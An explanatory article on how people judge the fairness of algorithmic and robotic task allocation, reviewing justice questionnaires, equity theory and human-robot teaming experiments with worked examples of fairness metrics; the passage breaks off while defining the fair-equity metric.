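# Perceived Fairness of Algorithmic Decisions and the Effect of Disclosing What the Algorithm Considers

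## How people judge whether an algorithm is fair

Perceived fairness is how fair a person judges a decision or a decision-maker to be. Psychologists have studied it in workplaces since the 1960s, mostly by asking employees about pay, promotion and how their bosses treat them. Researchers now ask people similar questions about algorithms, because software helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail, and because some robots and software agents that work in teams with people also assign the tasks. The reasons people give often have little to do with what the algorithm was designed to consider. One proposed remedy is to tell them what it considers.

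In a simple example, Ana and Ben decorate cookies, and a program decides who gets which batch. Letter cookies are easy because the decorator drags whole letters into place. Square cookies are tedious because the decorator has to build each letter by clicking one box at a time. Each round has one batch of each kind. In one round, Ana can finish ten letter cookies or three square ones, and Ben can finish eight or three. The program considers only speed. Giving Ana the letter cookies produces 10 + 3 = 13 cookies per round, while giving them to Ben produces 8 + 3 = 11, so Ana gets them every time. Ben says the program is unfair because he always gets the hard job.

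Ana and Ben are fictional, but *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (Chang, Baraka and colleagues, 2025) describes a study set in a virtual bakery with these two kinds of cookie. Its participants, too, judged the allocation by how difficult the tasks were, a factor the algorithm ignored.

### Scores, opinions and what people are told

A fairness metric is a formula that scores an allocation without using anyone's opinion of it. Suppose that over a shift of eight rounds, Ana and Ben each get eight batches, but all of Ben's are hard and none of Ana's are. The program gets a perfect score on a metric that counts batches and the worst possible score on one that counts hard batches. Computer scientists have written many such formulas, usually to compare groups of people. Demographic parity, for instance, requires that groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate, while equalized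 odds requires that the algorithm make errors at the same rates for each group. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021), a review of 39 studies, cites a survey of more than 20 formal definitions and notes that they often conflict.

Perceived fairness is how fair people say an algorithm is when asked. They may be misinformed, so a low rating does not show that a fairness metric is wrong. But a perfect score on the metric is no reason to expect a high rating unless people care about what the metric measures.

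Ben's manager could respond to the complaint by telling him which factors the program takes into account. This is criteria disclosure, and it describes a rule that holds in every round. Chang and colleagues added one to the instructions for their second experiment: "Robot Chris considers only the decoration cookie speeds" of the two teammates. Or the manager could explain why Ben got squares in this particular round. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) includes explanations of single decisions in fictional cases. In one of them, an insurer refuses its cheapest car premium to Sarah, a 35-year-old, and tells her about Claire, a similar past customer who had an accident the following year. Sarah can guess from the comparison that age and mileage matter, but she can't tell whether anything else does, and more examples like Claire wouldn't settle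 it. The word "only" in the description of Robot Chris rules out all other factors, including difficulty.

### Four kinds of fairness

Ben could mean several things by "unfair". Research on organisational justice, the study of how employees judge the fairness of their employers, distinguishes four kinds of fairness. The psychologist Jason Colquitt published a questionnaire covering all four in 2001, and found that a model with four kinds of justice fitted the data better than models with two or three. The items below paraphrase examples from *From Organizational Justice Perceptions to Turnover Intentions*, which used an Argentine adaptation of the questionnaire.

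| Kind | What it concerns | Example item | Ben's complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive | Who gets what | My pay and promotions reflect the effort I have put in | "I get all the hard batches" |
| Procedural | How the decision comes about | My organisation applies its procedures consistently | "It only looks at speed" |
| Informational | What people hear about the decision | My manager has given me reasonable explanations of the procedures | "Nobody told me how it works" |
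| Interpersonal | Whether people meet with respect | My manager has treated me politely | "It moves me around like a machine part" |

The four tend to go together. Binns and colleagues describe the usual reasoning from studies of human decision-makers: a thorough explanation helps people assess whether the procedure was just, and people who think it was are more likely to think the outcome was too. The same reasoning is used to argue for legal rights to an explanation. If it also holds for algorithms, telling Ben about the speed rule could change his view of the batches themselves, although he would still be clicking boxes.

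The questionnaire is awkward to apply to algorithms, however, because a program cannot be polite in the way a supervisor can. When Binns and colleagues tested Colquitt's items on hypothetical computer decisions, people struggled with some of them, such as whether they had been able to express their views and feelings, partly because the items assumed a human decision-maker. Starke and colleagues describe a version of interpersonal fairness for algorithms in which the system refrains from using protected data and respects privacy. That may be worth measuring, but it is very different from courtesy. The meaning of procedural fairness has shifted too. Some computer scientists use the term narrowly, for the choice of input factors, whereas social scientists usually include whether the rule is consistent and whether anyone can reverse a decision. Disclosing the criteria directly addresses the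 narrow sense, but Ben could accept speed as a factor and still object that he has no way to appeal.

### What a rating records

Most studies collect these judgements with Likert items, which are statements that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", usually on a five- or seven-point scale. Researchers average the ratings from several items into one score. They commonly report Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when people who agree with one item also tend to agree with the others.

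A high alpha shows that people answer a scale's items similarly, but the items may still measure different judgements. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) averaged six 7-point items about a hiring process and reached an alpha of 0.91, which counts as excellent. Some items asked whether the process was fair to job-seekers or to the employer, while others asked about its quality, such as whether it would lead to great hiring decisions or make mistakes. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) measured the perceived fairness of AI with three items, on whether its recommendations are trustworthy, fair and unbiased, and got an alpha of 0.87. So people who call AI fair also tend to call it trustworthy, but they may not mean the same thing by the two words. If a disclosure changed the average, the average alone would not show which judgements had changed.

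Other recent questionnaires measure more of the components of fairness separately. *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), a study of AI job interviewers with different avatars, used seven procedural and four distributive items adapted from Colquitt, plus four items on whether participants thought their own ethnicity or gender had influenced their treatment. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) used procedural, distributive and interpersonal scales, plus a single general item on whether hiring or bail decisions in the respondent's country are fair. Researchers can then compare how closely each kind of fairness is related to the general answer.

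A single item is quick to answer and lets people weigh whatever matters to them, but it doesn't record their reasons. Chang and colleagues asked whether, overall, the robot had allocated the tasks fairly between the participant and the teammate. If Ben answers 2 out of 7, he might be objecting to the hard batches, the speed rule or the lack of explanation of how the robot works. He might also just be in a bad mood, and there are no other items to check his answer against. The next line of the bakery study's questionnaire made up for this by asking people to elaborate on their rating, and task difficulty came up in their written comments.

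Even well-worded items can measure something other than fairness. Binns and colleagues found in early testing that people used statements about justice to express whether they agreed with the decision. They therefore put "I agree with the decision" first, ahead of four statements about understanding the process, the appropriateness of the factors, the fairness of the process and whether the person deserved the outcome. This lets people express disagreement separately, but it may still affect their other answers. One of the 19 participants in their laboratory study also doubted that the fairness questions made sense for a computer that only does what someone tells it to do.

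Nearly all of this evidence comes from Western democracies. Of the 39 studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed, 23 took place in the United States. In *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025) surveyed university students in Bangladesh about ride-sharing, beauty filters, advertising, educational recommendations and AI assistants, reasoning that fairness norms from elsewhere may not fit there.

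### Equity as a ratio

Why should difficulty matter so much to Ben, when he and Ana each get eight batches and, let us say, the same pay? The classic answer comes from Adams (1963), in *Toward an Understanding of Inequity*. Adams, a psychologist at General Electric, divided any exchange into inputs, which are what a person contributes (effort, skill, experience, seniority), and outcomes, which are what the person gets back (pay, status, enjoyable work). People compare their own balance of the two with someone else's, usually a co-worker's. *Equity Theory*, a reference page from Newcastle University, gives the rule in its familiar form as an equality of ratios:

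Ben's outcomes / Ben's inputs = Ana's outcomes / Ana's inputs

If Ana's shift costs her 4 units of effort and Ben's costs him 8, and each earns £120, then Ana gets £30 per unit and Ben gets £15, so by this rule Ben is right to complain. Dividing the same £240 into £80 for Ana and £160 for Ben would give both of them £20 per unit. But if the input is batches completed rather than effort, the original £120 each was already equitable, because each of them completed eight batches and earned £15 per batch.

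Perception is central to Adams's theory. An attribute counts as an input only if the person who has it recognises it and thinks it relevant to the exchange. In the paper's example, Paris-born bank clerks worked beside clerks from the provinces, doing identical work for identical wages. The Parisians were dissatisfied because they thought a Parisian upbringing deserved extra pay. The bank's management knew who came from Paris but did not consider it relevant.

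Telling the Parisians that the bank ignores birthplace would hardly have satisfied them, since that was what they objected to. Disclosing an algorithm's criteria has the same limitation. Ben can learn from it that the program does not count effort, but not whether effort should count, and he may well have decided that already.

Adams also expected Ana, who benefits from the arrangement, to feel some discomfort at the inequity, but only past a higher threshold, because people can attribute some overpayment to good luck. The evidence on this is mixed. *Equity Theory* cites a comparison of car dealers in which Dutch dealers reacted badly to inequity in either direction, while American dealers reacted badly only to inequity at their own expense. Critics also argue that relationships at work involve more than costs and rewards, and that the theory leaves out procedure. Still, designers can compute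 the ratio, and Chang and colleagues later based a metric on it, using task preferences as the outcomes and capabilities as the inputs.

### From disclosure to judgement

The program's rule affects Ben's rating through what he believes the rule to be. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, call this belief a mental model, meaning a person's internal picture of what a system contains, how it works and why it works that way. They hypothesise that people judge fairness primarily against this picture. If so, a system can pass every formal test and still seem unjust to people who misunderstand it.

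The path to Ben's judgement has four steps. First, the program acts and Ben gets the squares. Second, someone may or may not disclose something about how the program works. Third, Ben forms a mental model of the program from what he has heard, noticed and previously assumed. Fourth, he compares that model with his own norms and judges whether the program is fair.

Each step can fail. People may ignore the disclosure. Binns and colleagues found that participants generally paid no separate attention to explanations until the researchers put them in dialog boxes. Lindermayr and colleagues expect people with enough time and motivation to work through the information, and others to rely on surface cues and rules of thumb. People form a mental model even if nobody discloses anything. One of Binns's participants saw very precise figures in an explanation and concluded that the computer must be using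 arbitrary cut-offs.

Other factors influence the judgement itself, including whether the person got the result they wanted (outcome favourability) and whether they trust the organisation that runs the system. There can also be bleedover, in which one factor affects a rating meant to measure a different one. Point of view matters too. Ben judges in the first person, as someone who has to do the squares, while a supervisor looking at the same allocation judges in the third person and may consider only that 13 cookies are better than 11.

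Lindermayr and colleagues describe their framework as work in progress and have not yet tested it with data. They must first work out how to record people's fairness-related mental models, since they know of very little research that has tried to do so.

### Calibration

Chang and colleagues proposed transparency about what each algorithm considers as a way to "calibrate participants' mental models". Calibration means bringing people's beliefs and judgements into line with what the algorithm actually does, whether that raises or lowers their ratings. Suppose Ben rates the program 2 because he thinks it favours Ana for being the manager's friend. When he learns that it considers only speed, his rating rises to 4. Now suppose he instead rates it 6 because he thinks it rotates the hard batches and his turn with the letters is coming. The same true information lowers his rating to 3. Calibration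 has worked in both cases, but anyone trying to persuade Ben that the program is fair would count the second as a failure, and would have a reason to withhold the information or tell him a more soothing story. Binns and colleagues warn of this temptation, since an explanation could inflate people's sense of justice by playing on their cognitive biases.

Beliefs about what an algorithm considers are easier to calibrate than judgements of its fairness, because researchers can check the beliefs against the program but have no correct answer for fairness. Chang and colleagues had designed their algorithm to reason only about capabilities and preferences, so they called it unfair to the algorithm that participants marked it down over difficulty. That complaint is reasonable if a participant thinks the program weighs difficulty and does it badly. It is much weaker if the participant knows that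 the program ignores difficulty and objects to that. Disclosure can correct the first participant's mistake, but the second has made no mistake. Since both might give the same low rating, researchers have to ask people what they think the program considers as well as how fair they find it.

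## When unfairness of one kind changes ratings of another

One way to find out what Ben means by a rating of 2 is to ask narrower questions, such as whether the program was fair about the amount of work and about who did what. This only works if people can keep their answers separate. Chang, Trafton and colleagues tested whether they can in *Unfair! Perceptions of Fairness in Human-Robot Teams* (2021), using short animations of a robot and two people getting a restaurant ready. Unfairness of one kind often changed people's ratings of another kind.

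### Three metrics for a robot teammate

The restaurant study grew out of an earlier experiment on effort. In *Defining Fairness in Human-Robot Teams*, Chang, Pope and colleagues (2020) had 30 people sort items from a table into bins with a robot that was good at the maths problems involved but slow at moving objects. The experiment varied whether the robot showed "fluency", responding to the person's actions instead of solving a maths problem every two seconds, and whether it showed "effort", moving objects as fast as it could. Effort raised fairness ratings by 27%.

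The researchers concluded that visible exertion matters more than how the tasks are divided. But the experiment doesn't clearly separate the two, because in one of the versions without effort the robot moved no objects, which left all of that work to the person.

Participants' comments suggested two ideas of a fair division of work, either giving people the tasks they are good at or giving everyone the same mix of tasks. The researchers turned these into metrics called equality of capability and equality of task type. They added a third metric, equality of workload, which counts tasks.

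The restaurant study dropped task type and adapted the other two metrics to a team of two people, here called Chris and Pat, and a robot. It also added a metric for the robot's time, which might matter to the people the robot works beside. All three metrics compare Chris with Pat, because people are more likely to compare themselves with a human teammate than with a robot.

Workload = (tasks Chris completed − tasks Pat completed) / (total tasks ÷ number of team members)

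Capability = share of Chris's best tasks that Chris completed − share of Pat's best tasks that Pat completed

Time = (robot's time with Chris − robot's time with Pat) / (robot's time with Chris + robot's time with Pat)

The robot's "time with Chris" is the time it spends on the same type of task as Chris, leaving out any time when all three do the same thing. Each score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means balance. The experiment used absolute values, so a score of −0.5 counted as 0.5.

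### Four versions of the same job

The researchers recruited 95 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and showed each of them one animation about a minute long. In it, a team made up of Chris, Pat and a robot named Poli had six boxes to move, six rugs to vacuum and six bunches of flowers to cut. Chris was best at moving boxes and Pat at cutting flowers, while Poli could do everything equally well. Each team member completed six tasks, so the workload score was always 0. The capability score ended at either 0 or 0.5 and the time score at either 0 or 1, which made four versions of the animation, each with 22 to 25 viewers.

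In the version with both imbalances, Pat cut all six bunches of flowers. Chris moved three boxes and vacuumed three rugs, and Poli did the other three boxes and three rugs, always working on the same type of task as Chris. The final scores were:

- Workload: (6 − 6) / (18 ÷ 3) = 0
- Capability: 3/6 − 6/6 = −0.5, or 0.5 without the sign
- Time: (6 − 0) / (6 + 0) = 1

For each metric, participants then rated two statements on a 7-point scale, one giving a general principle and the other about whether Poli had been fair in that respect. They mostly agreed with all three principles, whichever version they had seen, and the researchers took this as support for the metrics. The support for the capability metric is weaker than it looks. Its principle was that working on tasks you are best at is a fair way to contribute, and someone can accept that without thinking that Chris and Pat should get equal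 shares of such tasks.

### How far each rating moved

Chang and colleagues expected people to notice whichever kind of unfairness the question was about, and people did. The researchers also expected the other kind to lower the rating further. The table shows how much the average rating fell when each factor was out of balance.

| What participants rated | Drop when capability was unbalanced | Drop when the robot's time was unbalanced |
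|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the robot's time | 0.82 | 1.42 |
| Fairness regarding capability | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| Fairness of the workload | Not significant (p = 0.14) | Not significant (p = 0.22) |

Time ratings depended mainly on time and less on capability. Capability ratings depended on both about equally, so someone who saw only these ratings could not tell whether Poli had taken Chris's boxes or ignored Pat.

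The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers set the time score to 1 but the capability score only to 0.5. But each imbalance lowered its own fairness rating by nearly the same amount (1.42 and 1.47), so participants seem to have found them about equally serious. The difference in how much each imbalance affected the other rating probably has another cause.

The bleedover from capability was significant for time ratings (F = 4.56) but not for workload ratings (F = 2.20). With 95 people, the difference between these results could easily be chance, so capability may have affected workload ratings too.

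The researchers also argued that the two kinds of unfairness reinforce each other, lowering capability ratings by more than the sum of their separate effects. That sum alone is nearly 3 points. The evidence for a further drop is an interaction with F = 3.92 and a reported p of 0.05, which falls just short of the usual cut-off of about 3.95 for a sample of this size. The claim isn't implausible, because *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996), a review of 45 samples, found that fair procedures were more strongly related to people's reactions when outcomes were poor, and that outcomes mattered more when procedures were unfair. But that review concerns how people react to decisions, not how they rate a robot's capability, and the restaurant result needs a larger sample before robot designers rely on it.

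### Who lost out?

Chang and colleagues treated both imbalances as unfair to Pat, who did more of the work Pat was best at and never worked alongside the robot. Treating the capability imbalance this way is odd, because the metric is based on the idea that people prefer tasks they are good at. By that standard Chris lost out, since Poli took half the boxes. One participant wrote that Poli had "robbed Chris of his chance to do only what he was good at".

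Participants also imagined themselves as Chris and as Pat and rated how fairly Poli had treated each of them. Pat's average rating fell from 6.04 to 4.98 when the robot spent all its time with Chris. The capability imbalance had no significant effect on either person's rating. Participants considered this imbalance unfair when asked about capability, but their ratings did not clearly show whom it had harmed. Perhaps some sided with Pat and others with Chris.

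Dropping the sign from the score hides this disagreement. The score also doesn't measure how much of their best work people get, only whether their shares match. If Poli moved every box and cut every flower, Chris and Pat would both be left with rugs, and the capability score would be a perfect 0. The researchers recommend that robots keep the scores close to 0, but warn that taking over a teammate's best tasks to balance the numbers could itself seem unfair.

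### A general bad impression

The effect of disclosing criteria depends on what causes the bleedover. If Ben rates everything low because he dislikes the program, telling him that it considers only speed may change his ratings little. But if he is guessing at what the program considers, the same information could replace his guess.

Dislike that spreads in this way is an example of the halo effect, in which an overall impression changes judgements of particular qualities. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 students one of two videotaped interviews with the same Belgian lecturer, who was warm and respectful towards students in one and cold and distrustful in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Students who saw the cold version also rated his accent and mannerisms worse.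 To check that he hadn't smiled more when playing the warm role, the researchers showed the tapes without sound to 34 other students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost identically in the two versions.

The halo effect here did more than fill in missing information, since students could see the lecturer's face and judge it. Most of those asked denied that liking or disliking him had influenced their other ratings, and students who saw the cold version believed that his looks, accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him. If people get cause and effect backwards when explaining their ratings, the written explanations in the restaurant study can't establish why bleedover occurred.

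The ratings are a better test of whether there was a halo effect. A general impression that Poli was unfair should have lowered the workload ratings, and probably the ratings of how Poli treated Chris, but neither fell significantly. Two faults that seem equally serious should also have halo effects of about the same size, but unbalanced time lowered capability ratings by 1.44 points, while unbalanced capability lowered time ratings by only 0.82. Nobody tested whether that difference exceeds chance, so a weak halo effect remains possible, though a strong one seems unlikely.

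Research on fairness between people also finds uneven spillover. *Distributive and procedural justice* reports an experiment with 120 psychology students in which the level of the outcome strongly affected how fair both the outcome and the procedure seemed, but the procedure affected how fair the outcome seemed only weakly and inconsistently.

### Guessing from what is clear

Fairness heuristic theory offers a different account. According to Cropanzano, Byrne and colleagues (2001) in *Moral Virtues, Fairness Heuristics, Social Entities, and Other Denizens of Organizational Justice*, it starts from a dilemma: accepting someone's authority can help people reach their goals, but it also exposes them to exploitation. People rarely have enough information to work out whether an authority deserves their trust, so they form a quick judgement of fairness from what they do know and use that judgement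 as a guide.

People use one kind of fairness to guess at another. A job applicant who hears only the result may infer from it whether the selection process was fair. In *Fairness Heuristics and Substitutability Effects*, Qin, Ren and colleagues found support for this in three studies of employees and students. The substitution was more likely among people with a strong need for definite answers. The theory predicts that people judge each kind of fairness largely independently when everything is clear.

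This could explain why workload ratings held steady, if viewers could easily see that everyone was busy throughout. It explains capability ratings less well, because they showed the most bleedover even though Chris's and Pat's strengths stayed on the screen for the whole animation. Perhaps viewers knew the strengths but lost count of the boxes, with three characters moving at once. Asking viewers how many boxes Chris moved would have helped test this, because the theory predicts less bleedover among those who answered correctly.

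The theory also gives extra weight to early information. van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke (1997), in *Procedural and Distributive Justice*, varied whether participants learned about a procedure before or after its outcome, and concluded that what comes first matters more. In the restaurant study, though, Poli began beside only one of the two people in all four versions, and time ratings still differed by 1.42 points, so viewers evidently took later events into account. Lind, Kray and Thompson (2001), in *Primacy Effects in Justice Judgments*, found that early unfairness had more influence only among participants who had been led to identify with their work group. Nobody in the restaurant study belonged to the team, which may also explain why the viewers did not show the effect.

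### What the questions asked

Some of this spillover may come from the questionnaire's wording. For the capability item, participants judged whether Poli was fair to both people "with respect to them working on tasks that they are best at". The researchers meant how much Chris and Pat got to work on those tasks. But participants could also take it to mean whether Poli treated them fairly while they worked, which makes it relevant that Poli helped Chris with the boxes while Pat cut flowers alone. One participant explained a capability rating by saying that Pat was doing what Pat was good at but got no help, whereas Chris did. This person seems to have understood the animation but read the question slightly differently than the researchers intended.

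The time item was harder to misread because it was about how much time Poli spent working with each person. This is consistent with the smaller effect that unfairness of another kind had on time ratings. The later bakery study by Chang and colleagues used almost the same wording for its capability item, so that item has the same ambiguity.

Question order may also have contributed to the bleedover. The published questionnaire lists workload first, then time, then capability, and bleedover increased in the same order. Each rating was followed by a request to explain it, so anyone who answered in that order had just written about Poli's time when they reached the capability question. Shuffling the questions would show whether this matters, and clearer wording would be an easy fix for the other problem. Neither change requires telling participants anything about the robot.

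### Differences between the animations

Participants may also have been partly right. Chang and colleagues published the scores as they stood after each of the six steps, and these show differences that do not appear in the final scores.

Both versions with balanced time ended with a time score of 0. In the one with balanced capability, Poli worked beside only one person until the third step, and ended up with two steps beside each. In the one with unbalanced capability, this lasted until the fifth step, and Poli ended up with one step beside each. People who gave the second version a lower rating for time might have been responding to this difference, which could account for part of the 0.82 points.

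Averaged over the six steps, the capability score was about 0.18 in the versions with balanced time and 0.19 in those with unbalanced time. That small difference can hardly explain the larger effect of time on capability ratings, which fell by 1.44 points.

Poli's actions also linked the factors. Each box it moved alongside Chris left one fewer for Chris to move, so the same action gave Chris company and took away some of Chris's best work. A participant who counts both is noticing a real connection, but that doesn't settle whether it is a mistake to count a factor that the question or the algorithm leaves out.

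Ratings collected at the end can't show when people changed their minds. Ahmad and Fukuchi's *Towards a Cognitive Model for Inferring Dynamic Fairness Perception* notes that research on human-robot teams still relies mainly on asking people to rate statements, and proposes a model for tracking perceived fairness during the work.

Of the four explanations, the ambiguous capability question seems to fit the largest effect best, and the differences between the animations may explain some of the smaller one. This is a judgement, because the study wasn't designed to separate the explanations. Bleedover may therefore not be a fixed habit of mind that any disclosure would have to overcome.

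### From watching to working

The participants were onlookers with nothing at stake. Chang and colleagues argued in 2021 that this makes little difference, citing research in which children divided resources fairly whether or not they stood to gain, but that research is weak support for a claim about adults at work. In the bakery paper, Chang and colleagues instead cited evidence that fairness matters more to team members than to observers such as supervisors, and questioned whether the capability metric matches team members' views.

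*Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* (2022) describes separate studies of people watching robot teams and people playing with them. The players strongly preferred the teams that divided the work fairly. But only 11 people took part in that comparison, and they may just have liked having less to do, since in one of the tasks the fairer team asked them to pick up one ball instead of two.

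Poli also assigned no work. The animation told viewers that each team member chose their own tasks, and Poli affected the others only through the jobs it left for them. Ben cannot choose his tasks. Tausch, Kluge and Adolph (2020), in *Psychological Effects of the Allocation Process in Human–Robot Interaction*, argue that three features shape an allocation decision: the criteria behind it, the worker's influence over it and how the worker hears about it. Their model is a proposal for research, not a set of findings. The restaurant scenario had no such decision, so viewers could judge Poli as a considerate or inconsiderate colleague but not as an allocator of other people's work.

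Finally, the researchers assumed that all the tasks were equally difficult and made each take the same time. This is easy to do in a cartoon, but people who decorated the cookies themselves noticed which ones were hard.

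## Task difficulty and the bakery experiments

In the bakery experiments, Chang and colleagues had participants decorate cookies themselves, whereas viewers in the restaurant study watched other people work. A simulated robot decided who got the easy letter cookies and who got the tedious square ones. The researchers designed one robot to be fair and predicted a rating of 7 out of 7 for it, but participants gave it an average of 3.33. Their comments mostly mentioned how hard the tasks were.

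### Inside the bakery

Each session at the bakery took about half an hour. The researchers first asked participants how much they liked various cookie themes, such as the local football team and its closest rival. Participants then practised both kinds of cookie in 30-second rounds, and the researchers converted their speed on each kind into a skill score between 0 and 1. In the first experiment, the average scores were 0.92 for letters and 0.26 for squares.

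Participants then completed two eight-round sessions, each with a different robot. In every round, the robot delivered one batch of cookies to the participant and one to a teammate, and both decorated for up to 30 seconds. A batch never ran out, so a faster decorator finished more cookies. Participants could watch the teammate's work on their screens. They had met a person they believed was this teammate, who then went to a computer next door. The researchers told them afterwards that the teammate was actually software.

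The deception let the researchers choose the teammate's skills and preferences, and so create teams that the two robots would treat very differently.

The researchers modelled the robot's job as a Markov decision process, a standard way to plan a series of actions. The robot tracks the batches left to deliver and those each person has received, and looks for the series of deliveries with the highest reward. It loses 1 point for an impossible delivery and earns nothing for any other action until the last batch is delivered. The final reward depends only on how many batches of each kind each person received, so the robot isn't penalized for giving someone four hard batches in a row.

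### How the robots score an allocation

The baseline robot uses the Efficient algorithm, whose reward is the team's average skill at the batches it receives:

Efficiency = (Ana's skill total + Ben's skill total) / number of batches

A person's skill total is their letter skill times their number of letter batches, plus their square skill times their number of square batches. Suppose Ana's skills are 0.9 for letters and 0.3 for squares, Ben's are 0.8 and 0.25, and there are eight batches of each kind. If Ana does all the letters and Ben does all the squares, her total is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and his is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so efficiency is 9.2 / 16 = 0.575. If each of them does four batches of each kind, the totals are 4.8 and 4.2, and efficiency is 9 / 16 = 0.5625. The Efficient robot gives Ana all the letters, although an even split would reduce output by only about 2%.

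The Fair algorithm ignores output and tries to balance the two people. It starts with a capability gap:

Capability gap = (Ana's skill total − Ben's skill total) / (number of batches ÷ number of people)

Full specialisation gives (7.2 − 2) / 8 = 0.65, and the even split gives (4.8 − 4.2) / 8 = 0.075. The restaurant metric counted only the kind of task each person was best at, while this one takes degrees of skill into account. Oddly, it also implies that Ana should get fewer of the easy batches because she is better at them. If Ana gets three letter batches and Ben gets five, the gap is about −0.07, which is slightly closer to 0 than with the even split.

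The algorithm calculates a preference gap in the same way, replacing skill with how much each person likes the theme of the cookies. It then combines the two gaps:

Unfairness = |capability gap + preference gap| / 2

Fair algorithm's reward = 1 − unfairness

The researchers wanted to detect unfairness to either person, so they used vertical bars to remove any minus sign. But the algorithm adds the gaps before removing the sign, so a positive gap can cancel a negative one. Suppose the square cookies celebrate the local football team and the letter cookies celebrate its rival. Ana's liking is 0.9 for the squares' theme and 0.1 for the letters' theme, while Ben's is 0.75 and 0.1.

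| Score | Ana does all letters, Ben all squares | Each does half of both |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0.575 | 0.5625 |
| Capability gap | 0.65 | 0.075 |
| Preference gap | −0.65 | 0.075 |
| Unfairness | 0 | 0.075 |

Full specialisation now gets a perfect fairness score, even though both gaps are large. Ben may not think that working for his own team makes up for having to click the boxes, though one could defend the score on those grounds. If a robot can score perfectly without balancing either skills or preferences, a perfect score is a weak basis for predicting what people will say about each.

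### The first experiment

The researchers simulated 500,000 teams with random skills and preferences and kept the 7,072 (1.4%) in which the Fair algorithm's fairness score exceeded the Efficient algorithm's by more than 0.60. For each participant, they found the most similar person in these teams and gave the software teammate the skills and preferences of that person's partner. This was a generous test of the Fair algorithm, because the two robots would have differed much less in most teams.

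To predict ratings, the researchers converted the fairness score to the questionnaire's 7-point scale. They predicted a rating of 7 for the Fair robot. The Efficient robot's fairness score was more than 0.60 lower, so its predicted rating could be at most about 3.4.

Six people took part, and their average ratings looked like this:

| Statement | Efficient robot | Fair robot |
|---|---|---|
| Working on what you are best at is a fair way to contribute | 5.00 | 6.00 |
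| The robot was fair about us working on what we are best at | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Working on what you prefer is a fair way to contribute | 4.83 | 4.33 |
| The robot was fair about us working on what we prefer | 4.00 | 4.17 |
| Overall, the robot allocated the tasks fairly | 2.67 | 3.33 |

The Fair robot was expected to lead by at least 3.6 points but led by only 0.66, a total of four points across six people, which could easily be noise. The average answer to the first statement in the table rose by a full point between the sessions, even though that statement is about a general principle and the choice of robot shouldn't affect it much.

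The Fair robot also lowered team output. Teams completed an average of 19.23 cookies with the Fair robot and 24.55 with the Efficient one. Some participants may have judged the Fair robot less favorably because of this, and Chang and colleagues inferred from the results that people prioritize team efficiency but still value fairness.

Participants rated both robots lower on overall fairness than on fairness about capabilities or preferences, which suggests that they had some other objection. In their comments on the Fair robot, they brought up factors that its designers had not included, mainly task difficulty. The researchers don't say how many of these comments there were, and the study had only six participants, but the explanation fits the ratings. The researchers also saw a parallel with the bleedover in the restaurant study, where one kind of unfairness lowered ratings of another kind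 of fairness.

### Did the robot really ignore difficulty?

The Fair algorithm contains no term for difficulty, but difficulty still affects it through speed. People decorate square cookies slowly because each letter takes many clicks. A skill score of 0.26 for squares therefore reflects the difficulty of the task at least as much as the person's skill.

In planning their second experiment, the researchers assumed skills between 0.20 and 0.32 for squares and between 0.63 and 1.00 for letters. On those assumptions, even the slowest letter decorator scores about twice as high as the fastest square decorator, so everyone is best at letters, the easy cookies. Participants who rated whether the robot was fair about "tasks that we are best at" were therefore also rating how it assigned the easy cookies. A participant who complained that the teammate had all the easy cookies might have been describing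 the capability gap in everyday language.

The algorithm does leave out effort. Ben works for the same 30 seconds as Ana and clicks a lot more, but each of his square batches adds only 0.25 to his skill total, while each of her letter batches adds 0.9 to hers. Chang and colleagues interpreted the sign of the restaurant metric by treating the person who contributed more as the one who lost out. If we apply that interpretation to the bakery, full specialisation is unfair to Ana, which Ben would find hard to understand.

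The preference scores don't measure the effort either, because they measure whether people like a theme. Someone who loves the local football team can still dislike clicking boxes.

The researchers therefore seem too lenient toward the algorithm in judging these complaints unfair. Its skill scores did not separate a person's ability from how awkward the cookie is, and participants had good reason to care about the difference. An experiment with tasks that take equally long but differ in tedium could separate these factors.

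### Judging from inside the team

Participants who were faster than their teammates wanted more of the work they did best, which the Fair algorithm takes away from them. In the restaurant study, by contrast, people had rated the robot as fairer when capabilities were balanced.

Chang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from point of view. The restaurant viewers judged in the third person, as a supervisor might, while the bakery participants judged in the first person, as members of the team. These labels are swapped once in the discussion section and again in the first research question, but they are correct in the introduction and conclusion.

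Point of view is a plausible explanation, but the jobs differed too. In the restaurant, Chris and Pat were best at different tasks, so each could do their best task without taking it from the other. In the bakery, everyone was best at letters and the supply was fixed, so an extra letter batch for one person meant one fewer for the other. Balance required the faster decorator to give up easy work. Onlookers might have objected to that as well, but the researchers didn't ask any.

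They cite *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* for the importance of point of view. In that study, the people who worked with the robots strongly preferred fair teams, but the results from onlookers were mixed. Fifty onlookers watched pairs of teams in two simple computer games and picked the team they would rather join. They picked the fair team 47% of the time in the game where fairness meant that every agent travelled the same distance, and 77% of the time in the game where it meant that every agent had the same number of jobs.

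Onlookers cared when one cook had to do everything, but they didn't seem to mind when one agent had further to go. Perhaps extra distance matters more to people who have to cover it themselves, and the same could be true of difficult cookies. The comparison with the people who worked alongside the robots is imperfect because they did a different task. The fair robots they worked with also aimed to be fair only to them, while the fair teams that onlookers saw aimed to be fair to every agent.

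### The fair-equity metric

After the first experiment, Chang and colleagues replaced the two gaps with a metric called fair-equity. It uses Adams's ratio of outcomes to inputs, with work on themes people like as the outcomes and their skills as the inputs:

Outcomes = (liking for letter theme × letter batches) + (liking for square theme × square batches)

Inputs = letter skill + square skill

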